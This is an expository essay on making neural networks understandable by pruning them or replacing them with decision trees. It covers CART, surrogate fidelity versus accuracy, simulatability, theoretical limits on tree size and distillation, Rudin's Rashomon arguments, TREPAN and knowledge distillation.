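# Simplifying Neural Networks to Make Them Understandable: Decision Trees, Smaller Networks, Pruning, and What Each Costs

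## What it means to simplify a model, and how success is measured

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an answer by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. A deep network has several layers. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. Anyone who has the finished network's file can print every weight. But there may be millions or billions of weights, few of them mean anything alone, and the printout would not help a doctor who wants to know why the network put a patient in the high-risk group.

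Simplifying a model means making it smaller or restricting its form so that people can understand it. Researchers do this by removing parts of the network or by replacing it with a simpler model, often a decision tree. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to input features, such as age, blood pressure or income, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Whether simplifying is worthwhile depends on how much understanding people gain, what the simpler model loses, and whether anyone can assess both.

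### A small tree

The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* uses a much-studied set of measurements on 150 irises, fifty from each of three species. For every flower the data give the length and width of the sepals and of the petals. A tree with two tests and three leaves sorts them:

- Petal length at most 2.45 cm: *Iris setosa*.
- Petal length above 2.45 cm, petal width at most 1.75 cm: *Iris versicolor*.
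- Petal length above 2.45 cm, petal width above 1.75 cm: *Iris virginica*.

One flower in the set has sepals 5.6 cm long and 3.0 cm wide, and petals 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. Its petal length exceeds 2.45 cm, which rules out *setosa*. Its petal width is under 1.75 cm, so the tree correctly classifies it as *versicolor*, without using the sepal measurements. A reader can see which features matter and at what values the answer changes, which is the kind of understanding people hope to get from trees. The tree misclassifies six of the 150 flowers (4%), but it was built from those same flowers, so its error on new ones could be higher.

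CART, the method that Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, grows such trees one test at a time. It tries every useful threshold on every feature and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared class shares. At the top of the iris tree, each species makes up 1/3 of the flowers, so the impurity is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The petal-length test puts all fifty *setosa* flowers in one group (impurity 0) and the remaining hundred, split evenly between the other two species, in the other (impurity 1/2). The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 1/3. CART then repeats the procedure within the group that is still mixed.

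If nothing stops it, CART carries on until every leaf is pure, by which time the tree fits the quirks of individual flowers. So it then prunes branches, looking for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + α × number of leaves,

where α is the price of a leaf. The three-leaf iris tree scores 0.04 + 3α. Without the petal-width test, fifty flowers come out wrong and the score is 0.33 + 2α. The smaller tree therefore wins only if one leaf fewer is worth 29 percentage points of error, and for irises it plainly isn't. Breiman's group set α by testing on data held back from training. Their aim was accuracy on new cases, and a readable tree came along with it.

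### Removing parts, or substituting another model

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish two ways to simplify a model. Pruning simplifies a model within its own class, so a pruned network is still a network. Substitution replaces the model with one from a class that people find easier to read.

Pruning can remove input features, individual connections, or larger parts of a network. Choosing which features to drop is hard because *p* features have 2^*p* possible subsets, so nineteen medical variables have more than half a million. Setting a single weight to zero removes one connection but keeps every neuron. Analysts can also remove whole neurons, whole layers, or blocks such as attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another). A network's sparsity is the share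 of its weights that are zero.

Vidal and Ferry's reasons for pruning networks are to save memory and energy, increase speed, and make the networks easier to use inside other optimisation software. They don't list understanding, but their survey classes pruning as a transparency topic because they treat simplicity as a practical proxy for transparency. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but a network that has lost nine tenths of its weights may still have millions left, so we need separate evidence that it is easier to follow.

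In substitution, the analyst can train a tree either on the original data, ignoring the network, or on the network's outputs. The second method is called distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student.

### Replacement and surrogate

Suppose a hospital has a network that flags patients at risk, and someone trains a decision tree to imitate it. The tree is a replacement if the hospital switches off the network and uses the tree instead, in which case the tree's mistakes become the hospital's. It is a surrogate if the network keeps flagging patients and staff consult the tree to learn how the network works. (Vidal and Ferry use "surrogate" more broadly, for any simple model that imitates a complex one.) The same tree could serve either purpose, but the criteria for a good tree differ.

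A simple model's accuracy is the share of test cases *x* in which its answer, *W*(*x*), matches the true answer, *h*(*x*). Its fidelity is the share in which *W*(*x*) matches *B*(*x*), the answer of the network it stands for. For numerical predictions, both can be measured as one minus the average error.

Both measures go back at least to the 1990s, when programs such as TREPAN extracted decision trees from the modest networks of the time. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (similar rules from similar training data) and comprehensibility. In 2004 Zhi-Hua Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, a student that repeats the error gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

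Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* restates Zhou's conclusion that one should decide on the purpose first, then optimise accuracy for a replacement or fidelity for a surrogate, without looking for a compromise. Bewley adds that a surrogate that predicts better than its network is a bad result. In the hospital example, if the network misses heart attacks in younger women and the tree catches them, staff who study the tree will wrongly believe that the network is safe for those patients.

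The distinction between accuracy and fidelity matters more when the network is less accurate, because the two can differ only on cases the network gets wrong. For a network that is 99% accurate, they differ by at most one percentage point, but for weaker networks the gap can be wide. If a network answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly and a tree gives the same answer as the network in 92, the tree's accuracy depends on how many of the eight disagreements are on cases the network got wrong. The tree must be right in those cases, since there are only two possible answers.

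| Where the 8 disagreements fall | Tree right, network right | Tree right, network wrong | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All where the network is right | 82 | 0 | 82% |
| Four where it is right, four where it is wrong | 86 | 4 | 90% |
| All where the network is wrong | 90 | 8 | 98% |

A tree with 92% fidelity to a network that is 90% accurate can have any accuracy from 82% to 98%. If the tree disagreed with the network equally often on the network's errors and on its correct answers, the tree's accuracy would be 83.6%. Equal accuracy doesn't determine fidelity either. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 cases may fail on the same ten, for a fidelity of 100%, or on ten different ones, for a fidelity of 80%.

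Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates should not be used in decisions such as bail or parole, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues partly that a surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong account of the model one time in ten, so nobody can rely on it. This seems a little too quick, because anyone who can run both models can find the cases where they differ and set those aside.

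Rudin's other argument is harder to answer. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, and leave race out. In the American data she has worked with, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore match most of the original model's predictions by using race, which the original model never received. Because fidelity measures how often the two models' predictions agree, the surrogate would have high fidelity even though it gave a false account of how the original model works.

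### Simulatability

Neither measure shows whether a person can understand the simplified model, which is the reason for simplifying it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Many later writers start from this definition. The iris tree meets it easily because the tree is small. Since simulatability depends on size, Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

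*Interpretability in ML*, a forum overview, gives the example of a tree with a billion nodes. If the tree is evenly balanced, each prediction takes only 29 tests. A person could trace one patient's path and get the right output, but would have seen only 29 of roughly half a billion tests and would still have almost no idea what happens to the next patient. Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one that depends on the model's total size and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction, and a tree can do very well on the second but terribly on the first.

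A network with four inputs, two neurons in the middle and three outputs has only fourteen connection weights, so a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) therefore does not classify trees as always simulatable or networks as never simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that even if each rule is trivial, with enough rules nobody can work out the decision in their head.

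Trees still have one advantage over that tiny network because each part of a tree has its own meaning, a property Lipton discusses separately as decomposability. The test "petal length at most 2.45 cm" describes a flower, whereas the output of a middle neuron is usually a weighted blend with no name. A tree loses most of this advantage when its features mean little on their own, such as the brightness of single pixels or columns with anonymous labels.

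*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, another forum post, objects to treating simulatability as the whole of understanding. It argues that a model people can simulate can be no better than people are. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which picks a move in a game by trying many possible continuations. If a person could simulate the search, that person could beat the program.

Following a procedure is much easier than finding it, so this claim goes too far in general, though it seems right for systems whose strength lies in the sheer amount of calculation they do. For example, Breiman's group used 19 variables recorded on 215 heart-attack patients to derive a three-question test for identifying those likely to die within thirty days. The questions cover the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and whether the heart showed sinus tachycardia (a fast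 rhythm). Anyone can apply the test by hand, and the American Mathematical Society column reports that it was more accurate than any other known test.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, and there is no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers asked people to estimate a linear model's output and measured how far off they were. The 2020 study instead gave people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. The two methods may rank models differently, because people could be slightly off every time with one model, but exactly right on most questions and far off on the rest with another.

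### Counting instead of testing people

Studies with people are slow, so most research uses a complexity proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree, its depth, the number of features it uses, or the number of connections left in a network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) quotes the definition of simulatability, which is based on what a human can calculate, and then caps the depth of ordinary decision trees to meet it. The cap keeps each path short but doesn't show whether anyone can follow the resulting tree.

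Different proxies can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *Predicting hypertension using machine learning*, which uses data from the Qatar Biobank, presents a tree with 8 levels and 20 leaves. Rudin cites the old rule of thumb that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. If the bottom level holds only leaves, no patient faces more than seven tests, so the tree just about meets that limit. But the 20 leaves amount to 20 separate rules, which is far over it. A nurse with one patient would care about the number of tests, while an auditor who has to approve the whole tree would care about the number of rules.

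Proxies can also mislead when the things they count differ in kind. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) show a toy dataset with two features on which an ordinary tree needs six tests and a depth of four. Their tree needs only two nodes, because each node can apply a whole curve to a feature instead of a single threshold. They argue that readers can understand a plot of the curve at a glance. That may well be true, but the drop from six to two doesn't establish it, because some of the complexity has moved into the nodes.

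Who can check a simplified model depends on the measure. Measuring accuracy requires the true answers, which take thirty days to arrive in the heart-attack example. Measuring fidelity doesn't require true answers, but it does require running the original network, and a company that sells predictions from a proprietary model may not let outsiders do that. Anyone who has the simplified model can count its leaves or weights. Testing whether people understand it requires giving them a task and seeing how they do.

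## When theory says a simple model can match a complex one

We can sometimes prove whether a small enough decision tree exists before training one to replace a network. Some functions have no such tree, even though a modest network computes them exactly.

### Two functions that defeat small trees

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a decision tree reads one bit per test. If the path to a leaf skips some bit, flipping that bit changes the parity, but the string still reaches the same leaf, so the leaf is wrong for one of the two strings. A tree that is always right must therefore test all *n* bits on every path, which means each leaf holds exactly one string. Since there are 2^*n* strings, the tree has 2^*n* leaves, or 1,048,576 leaves for 20 bits.

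Accepting some errors barely helps. If all strings are equally likely, a leaf whose path doesn't test every bit is right exactly half the time. A tree with 1,000 leaves can test every bit of at most 1,000 of the million-odd strings, so its accuracy is at most 50.05%.

A network needs only *n* hidden neurons. Each adds up the bits and outputs 1 if the total reaches its threshold, and the thresholds are 1 through *n*. If the string contains three ones, the first three neurons output 1 and the rest output 0. The final neuron adds the outputs with alternating signs, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for three ones and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 for four.

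Continuous features cause milder trouble. Suppose two features, *x*1 and *x*2, each range from 0 to 1, all points of the square are equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" when *x*2 is larger than *x*1. The boundary is the diagonal *x*1 = *x*2, but a tree that tests one feature at a time can only cut the square into upright rectangles. Divide the square into *k* vertical strips and give each strip one threshold on *x*2, halfway up the stretch of diagonal that crosses it. The threshold and the diagonal enclose two small triangles in which the tree is wrong. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2*k*), so its area is 1/(8*k*²). There are 2*k* triangles, and the total error is

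2*k* × 1/(8*k*²) = 1/(4*k*).

An error of 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves at two per strip. No other arrangement of 50 leaves does better. If the diagonal runs through a leaf's rectangle for a horizontal distance *d*, the rectangle contains a square of side *d* that the diagonal cuts in half. The leaf assigns one class to the whole rectangle, so it misclassifies one of the halves, an area of *d*²/2. These distances add up to 1 over all the leaves, so the total error is smallest when they are equal, which gives 1/(2*L*) for *L* leaves, or 1% for 50. A single neuron that checks whether *x*2 − *x*1 is positive makes no errors.

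Both functions are easy for a person to understand as "count the ones" and "see which number is bigger." The trees are large only because each test looks at one feature. For the second function, someone who suspects that the difference matters can add *x*2 − *x*1 as a feature, and then one test is enough. Tree size also depends on how many features affect the answer. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) uses the standard fact that any function of *k* bits fits in a tree with 2^*k* leaves. Parity is the worst case, but the parity of three bits takes only eight leaves, even if the data contain a hundred bits.

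### Recovering a tree hidden in a network

Some networks do compute something a small tree could compute, though nobody can tell by looking at the weights. Boix-Adserà asks when an algorithm can get the tree out, and begins by defining PAC-distillation. (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) Take a source class of models, such as networks, and a target class, such as trees. An algorithm PAC-distils one into the other if, for every source model *f* and every distribution of inputs, it returns a target model *g* such that

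P[*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of disagreements, or one minus the lowest acceptable fidelity, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample of inputs leads to more disagreement than that. The algorithm receives the sample and all of *f*, including its weights, whereas in ordinary PAC-learning it would receive only the sample and the labels *f*(*x*). Distillation can't be harder than learning, since the algorithm can use *f* to compute the labels.

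Boix-Adserà relies on the linear representation property to make distillation easier than learning. Every path from the top of a decision tree defines a condition, such as "feature 3 is 1 and feature 7 is 0", which has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network has the property for that tree if, for every input, the value of each condition equals a weighted sum of the network's neuron outputs, with weights below some fixed size.

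The algorithm then works in two phases:

- It starts with conditions on one feature and checks which of them a weighted sum of neuron outputs can reproduce. It discards those that fail, extends the survivors by one more feature, and checks again. The search stays manageable because Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number of conditions can pass while the weights stay small.
- From the surviving conditions it assembles the tree that agrees most often with the network.

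If the network computes a tree and has the property for that tree, this method recovers a tree of the same size with fidelity of at least 1 − ε. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of features, neurons and tree nodes, meaning it grows like a fixed power of them. But unless the inputs are uniformly distributed, it also grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. This is manageable for a balanced tree, where that quantity is roughly the number of leaves, but it could make the method too slow to use for a lopsided tree with few leaves and one very long path.

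Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 binary features, with five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. At depth 3, keeping the 50 most promising conditions at each step, it recovered all five trees, with accuracy that rounded to 100%, after checking about 1.4% of the possible conditions. At depth 5, it had to keep 1,000 per step to recover four of the five, and its version of the fifth was right on 97% of inputs. Keeping only ten per step at that depth lowered accuracy to between 69% and 81%. So the property can hold in practice, at least for networks trained on labels produced by a tree. A network trained on photographs or hospital records may not compute anything like a tree, and Boix-Adserà accepts that in that case copying it into a small tree may be impossible.

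Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect when the target class can match every source model to any degree of accuracy. In that case, log(1/δ)/ε sample inputs, rounded up, are enough for fidelity of 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ, however large the two classes are. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, that is 300 inputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one.

The result is less useful than it sounds. If the number of possible inputs is finite, perfect distillation means that the target class already contains an exact copy of every source model, so the algorithm needs no data. By that standard, the 20-bit parity network distils perfectly into a tree with about a million leaves. The theorem also doesn't limit how long it takes to find the copy.

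People who simplify a network to read it usually limit the size of the tree, so they can't expect an exact copy and instead look for the best tree within the limit. This task is called agnostic distillation, and Boix-Adserà constructs classes of models for which the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs. The samples are needed because a simple model that must make some mistakes should make them on rare inputs, and finding out which inputs are rare takes data. The construction is artificial, since the model to be copied always outputs 0, and ordinary cases may need far fewer samples.

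### Finding the smallest tree

Even if a small tree exists, finding it may take too long. Boix-Adserà has to look inside the network because finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even if you can query the network on any input. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for many others that have no known fast method. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

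Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest tree equivalent to an ensemble, a group of trees that vote. To see why, one can build an ensemble from *m* small trees, each of which votes yes when one of *m* conditions holds, and *m* − 1 trees that always vote no. This ensemble outputs yes only if all *m* conditions hold. If no setting of the variables makes them all hold, the ensemble always outputs no, and the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf that outputs no. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest tree could therefore solve satisfiability by checking whether the tree was that leaf.

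In the same year, Barceló and colleagues compared classes of models by how hard it is to compute explanations of single predictions. One such explanation is the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would get it accepted. For a tree over yes-or-no features, one can find it by counting the tests the applicant fails on the path to each accepting leaf and choosing the path with the fewest. For a network the problem is NP-hard, because networks can encode satisfiability too. Neither trees nor linear models were easier for every kind of explanation. The smallest set of features that is enough to determine the prediction is easy to find for a linear model but NP-hard to find for a tree.

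These results give some support to the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees, but only in terms of worst-case computing time. They don't measure what people understand. NP-hard problems can also often be solved in practice. According to Vidal and Ferry, the best general solvers for one large family of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

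### Breiman's Occam Dilemma

So far the simple model has had to match a particular network. A replacement has more freedom, since only its accuracy matters.

Breiman doubted that this freedom would help. In a 2001 paper he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam Dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He also observed that for many datasets, a large number of different models have about the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

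Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman overlooked how the two ideas interact: if there are many good models, some are probably simple. She also thinks that by "simple" he meant only linear models and the trees that CART produces. Her own standard is a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes trees that modern software has optimised as a whole, and additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results.

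CART can fail to find an accurate tree even when a small one exists. Suppose the answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and the data also contain many irrelevant bits. A tree with four leaves can classify every case correctly. But splitting on either of the two relevant bits alone produces two evenly mixed groups, each with a Gini impurity of 1/2, the same as before the split. Gini impurity therefore gives CART no basis for choosing the relevant bits over the irrelevant ones.

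The mathematical case comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They define the Rashomon set of a class as all the models whose loss on the training data (the penalty for errors) is within a margin θ of the lowest loss in that class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. In outline, the argument goes:

1. The complex class contains a large set of models that are nearly as good as its best.
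2. Every one of these good models has a simple model close to it.
3. Models that are close to each other have similar losses.
4. **Therefore** some simple models are nearly as good as the best complex one.

If every complex model has a simple one within distance *r*, then every ball of radius *r* contains at least one simple model. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of radius *r* that fit inside the Rashomon set.

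The premise about similar losses holds almost automatically for yes-or-no predictions if "close" means that two models agree on most inputs. A simple model that agrees with a complex one on 98% of cases can be at most two percentage points less accurate.

The premise about nearby simple models can therefore be enough on its own. If a simple model agrees with the best complex model on 98% of cases, its accuracy is at most two percentage points lower, whether or not there are other good models. When the Rashomon set is large, a simple model can differ more from the best one and still fall within the set. A large set also gives people many simple models to choose from.

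In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call it reasonable to assume that there is usually a simple model close to a complex one, partly because trees can approximate any function. But the tree may have to be enormous, so this property is no evidence that it will fit on a sheet of paper. For parity, every tree with 1,000 leaves disagrees with the network on almost half of all inputs. More generally, one guarantee that Semenova and colleagues list covers models that are constant on each of *N* pieces, as trees are. For reasonably smooth functions of *d* features, the error is at most a constant times *N* to the power −1/*d*. Halving that bound takes 2^*d* times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many for ten features. Real problems often depend mainly on a few features, so they may need far fewer pieces than this bound suggests.

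The same paper gives a numerical example that treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will include a good one with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% are good, the same probability requires a sample of 5,156. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Simple models share a structure, so they could all lie in a part of the class that contains no good models. Semenova and colleagues also say that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and methods. An analyst can instead run several very different methods. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

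### From noisy labels to many good models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large number of good models to noise in the labels. Labels are noisy when the features don't fully determine the outcome, as in predicting whether a released prisoner will commit a crime within two years, or when someone recorded the outcome wrongly. Their explanation has four steps.

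**Noise makes losses more variable.** If a model is wrong on a share *p* of cases, the variance of its loss is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a loss variance of 0.09. Flipping a random fifth of the labels raises its error rate to 26% and its loss variance to 0.19.

**When losses vary more, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its true error can grow.** The main term in the proven bound is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it grows by nearly half in this example.

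Analysts notice the gap when they test on data held back from training, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of models. When Semenova's group added noise to four datasets and used this kind of testing to choose the depth of CART trees, the chosen depth fell.

**A larger share of models is good in the simpler class.** They prove this for fully grown trees of neighbouring depths, assuming that every leaf of every good tree has a clear majority of correctly classified cases and that the data contain enough features that are useless on their own. Calculations with trees and linear models on 19 datasets supported the same conclusion.

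The last step can mislead because the Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best of their own class. For 20-bit parity, every tree that tests at most 19 bits on any path is exactly 50% accurate over the full set of strings, which is no better than guessing. These trees all tie for best, so the Rashomon ratio of their class is 1, the highest possible value. A high ratio in the simple class is encouraging only if the analyst has already found that the simple class predicts as well as the complex one, and in this account that finding comes from the third step. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the held-out test, which anyone can run without the theory.

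Noise also narrows the accuracy gap between models. If labels flip at random with probability ρ, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, so a network that is five points better than a tree on clean labels is only three points better when a fifth of the labels are wrong. More models then fall within a fixed margin of the best, which may explain part of why Semenova and colleagues counted more good trees on average when they added noise to 12 datasets. If the noise is there because the outcome is partly a matter of chance, three points is all that anyone could gain by using the network. But if the flips are clerical errors, the tree is still five points worse at predicting patients' true conditions.

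Noise also can't produce an accurate simple model if the simple class doesn't contain one. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the parity network still scores 80% and a tree with 1,000 leaves still scores about 50%. With few examples, an analyst might fail to learn the network and settle for something simpler, but unreliable training becomes a weaker argument for simple models as the data grow. Rudin requires both enough noise and a simpler class that can represent the complex one sufficiently well. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

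Rudin limits the argument to tables of data with uncertain outcomes, such as records on credit, health or crime. She regards computer vision and language as non-noisy problems, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate there.

That limit seems right for images, but it has exceptions. Recognizing handwritten digits is a non-noisy problem, yet almost any method does well on it, as Rudin and colleagues point out, because the classes lie far apart. Language is an exception in the other direction. Many language models learn by predicting the next word, which the preceding words rarely determine. This is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, yet large networks are far better at it than small models, probably because no small model comes close to computing what the large ones do. The premise that a simple model lies near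 the complex one would then fail however noisy the labels are.

### Copying a chosen model

The Rashomon argument is about fitting data, and it is much less useful for copying a network already in use. The labels are then the network's own outputs, which contain no noise and may follow a complicated function. Rudin and colleagues note that Rashomon sets can be extremely small in such cases. They conclude that approximating a chosen model will generally involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit, whereas working with real, noisy labels will not. For noisy labels, "may not" would be safer than "will not", because the claim depends heavily on a simple model being nearby.

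Suppose that for a fifth of a hospital's patients, the outcome is a coin toss given everything in their records. The network still has to assign each of them to a risk group, and it may do so along an irregular boundary left over from its training. A tree that matches the network on all other patients but classifies half of the coin-toss patients differently has the same expected accuracy, because any guess about them is right half the time. However, its fidelity to the network is only 90%. To raise that figure, the tree would need extra branches that trace the irregular boundary, which would make it harder to read but no more accurate.

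A hospital can therefore hope to replace its network with a small tree with little or no loss of accuracy. If it wants a surrogate instead, it should expect to give up some fidelity for simplicity, unless its network already computes a small tree, as the networks in Boix-Adserà's experiments did.

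## Training a tree or a smaller network to copy a large one

Without a proof, the only way to find out whether a small tree can copy a particular network is to train one and measure how often it agrees with the network. Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses the network's weights, but most copying methods need only its outputs, so they work on any model that someone can run.

### TREPAN

A program that grows a tree from data soon runs short of it. After four rounds of splitting, 303 heart patients are in groups of about nineteen, which is too few for choosing a fifth test with any confidence. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995, gets around this by using the network as an oracle, meaning a source of labels for any input the program makes up. It grows a tree like this:

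1. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's outputs.
2. It picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits that one first.
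3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach the leaf, TREPAN makes up the number with artificial ones. Each must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf, and the network labels it.
4. TREPAN finds the single-feature test that best separates the classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions.
5. A new branch becomes a final leaf if TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases there belong to one class. Otherwise it joins the queue for splitting.
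6. Growth stops when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

Step 4 produces tests of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", for example at least two of chest pain, age over 60 and high cholesterol. TREPAN adds one condition at a time and either keeps *m* or raises it by one. A single test of this kind can check whether at least 11 of 20 bits are ones, whereas a tree that reads one bit at a time needs 352,716 leaves. A chain of twenty such tests could compute the parity of 20 bits, but TREPAN can't build it because it doesn't let a path use the same feature in two tests that can each be met in more than one way. Without this rule, finding artificial cases that satisfy both tests could become a hard satisfiability problem.

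Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a widely used alternative to CART. "Conditions" in the table counts each condition in an *m*-of-*n* test separately.

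| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 / TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155 / 10 | 155 / 36 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

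TREPAN's trees did well as replacements for the network. They beat C4.5's trees on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree closed four fifths of the gap between C4.5 and the network.

The promoter tree would make a poor surrogate for the network. It disagrees with the network on 14.3% of cases and is 3.0 points less accurate. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so only the tree is right on 5.65% of cases and only the network on 8.65%. The network makes errors on 9.4% of cases, and the tree classifies about three fifths of those correctly. Someone who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would therefore miss most of its failures. For the voting data, the same calculation shows that the tree classifies correctly about one sixth of the cases the network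 gets wrong.

TREPAN's artificial examples can also be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, from that feature's own distribution in the training data, which loses the correlations between features. Suppose two parties of equal size always vote as opposing blocs on 15 bills. Only two voting records exist, but a program that draws each vote separately will produce one of them only once in 16,384 tries on average. No politician has any of the other records, and nothing in training determined how the network should classify them. TREPAN may use several of its 15 tests to separate them. This problem doesn't affect the fidelity figures in the table, because Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real cases held back from training, but it may affect the choice of tests.

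Craven and Shavlik's evidence on comprehensibility is much weaker. They called it "problematic to measure", so they counted tests and conditions instead of asking anyone to use the trees, and argued that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. For protein coding, TREPAN's tree is so much smaller (10 tests against 155, and 36 conditions against 155) that the conclusion is hard to doubt. For heart disease, it has fewer tests than C4.5's but more conditions, so the answer depends on which you count. An *m*-of-*n* test may also be harder to follow than its number of conditions suggests, since there are ten ways to meet exactly three conditions out of five.

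### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

TREPAN used only the class the network predicted. Most networks also produce a score for each class, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. The probabilities hold extra information. If a network labels an image "3" but gives "8" some probability, the image probably looks a little like an 8.

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, trace the use of this information to two earlier papers. In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to reproduce the logits of deep ones. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name "knowledge distillation" and a more general method, which softens the probabilities with a temperature *T*:

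probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit for class *i*. Suppose that the logits for "3", "8" and "1" are 5, 2 and −3. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%, so the student learns almost nothing about "1". At *T* = 4 they are 62%, 29% and 8%. The student trains on a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the true label and one for departing from the teacher's softened probabilities. At very high temperatures, the second penalty amounts to matching the logits, as Ba and Caruana had done.

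Liu's group applied logit matching to ordinary decision trees. A classification tree has no logits to match, so they trained the tree to predict all of the network's logits at once. For handwritten digits, the target for each training image is the network's ten logits. CART chooses the splits that leave the logits in each group as close as possible to the group's average. Each leaf stores that average, and the tree predicts the class with the highest value.

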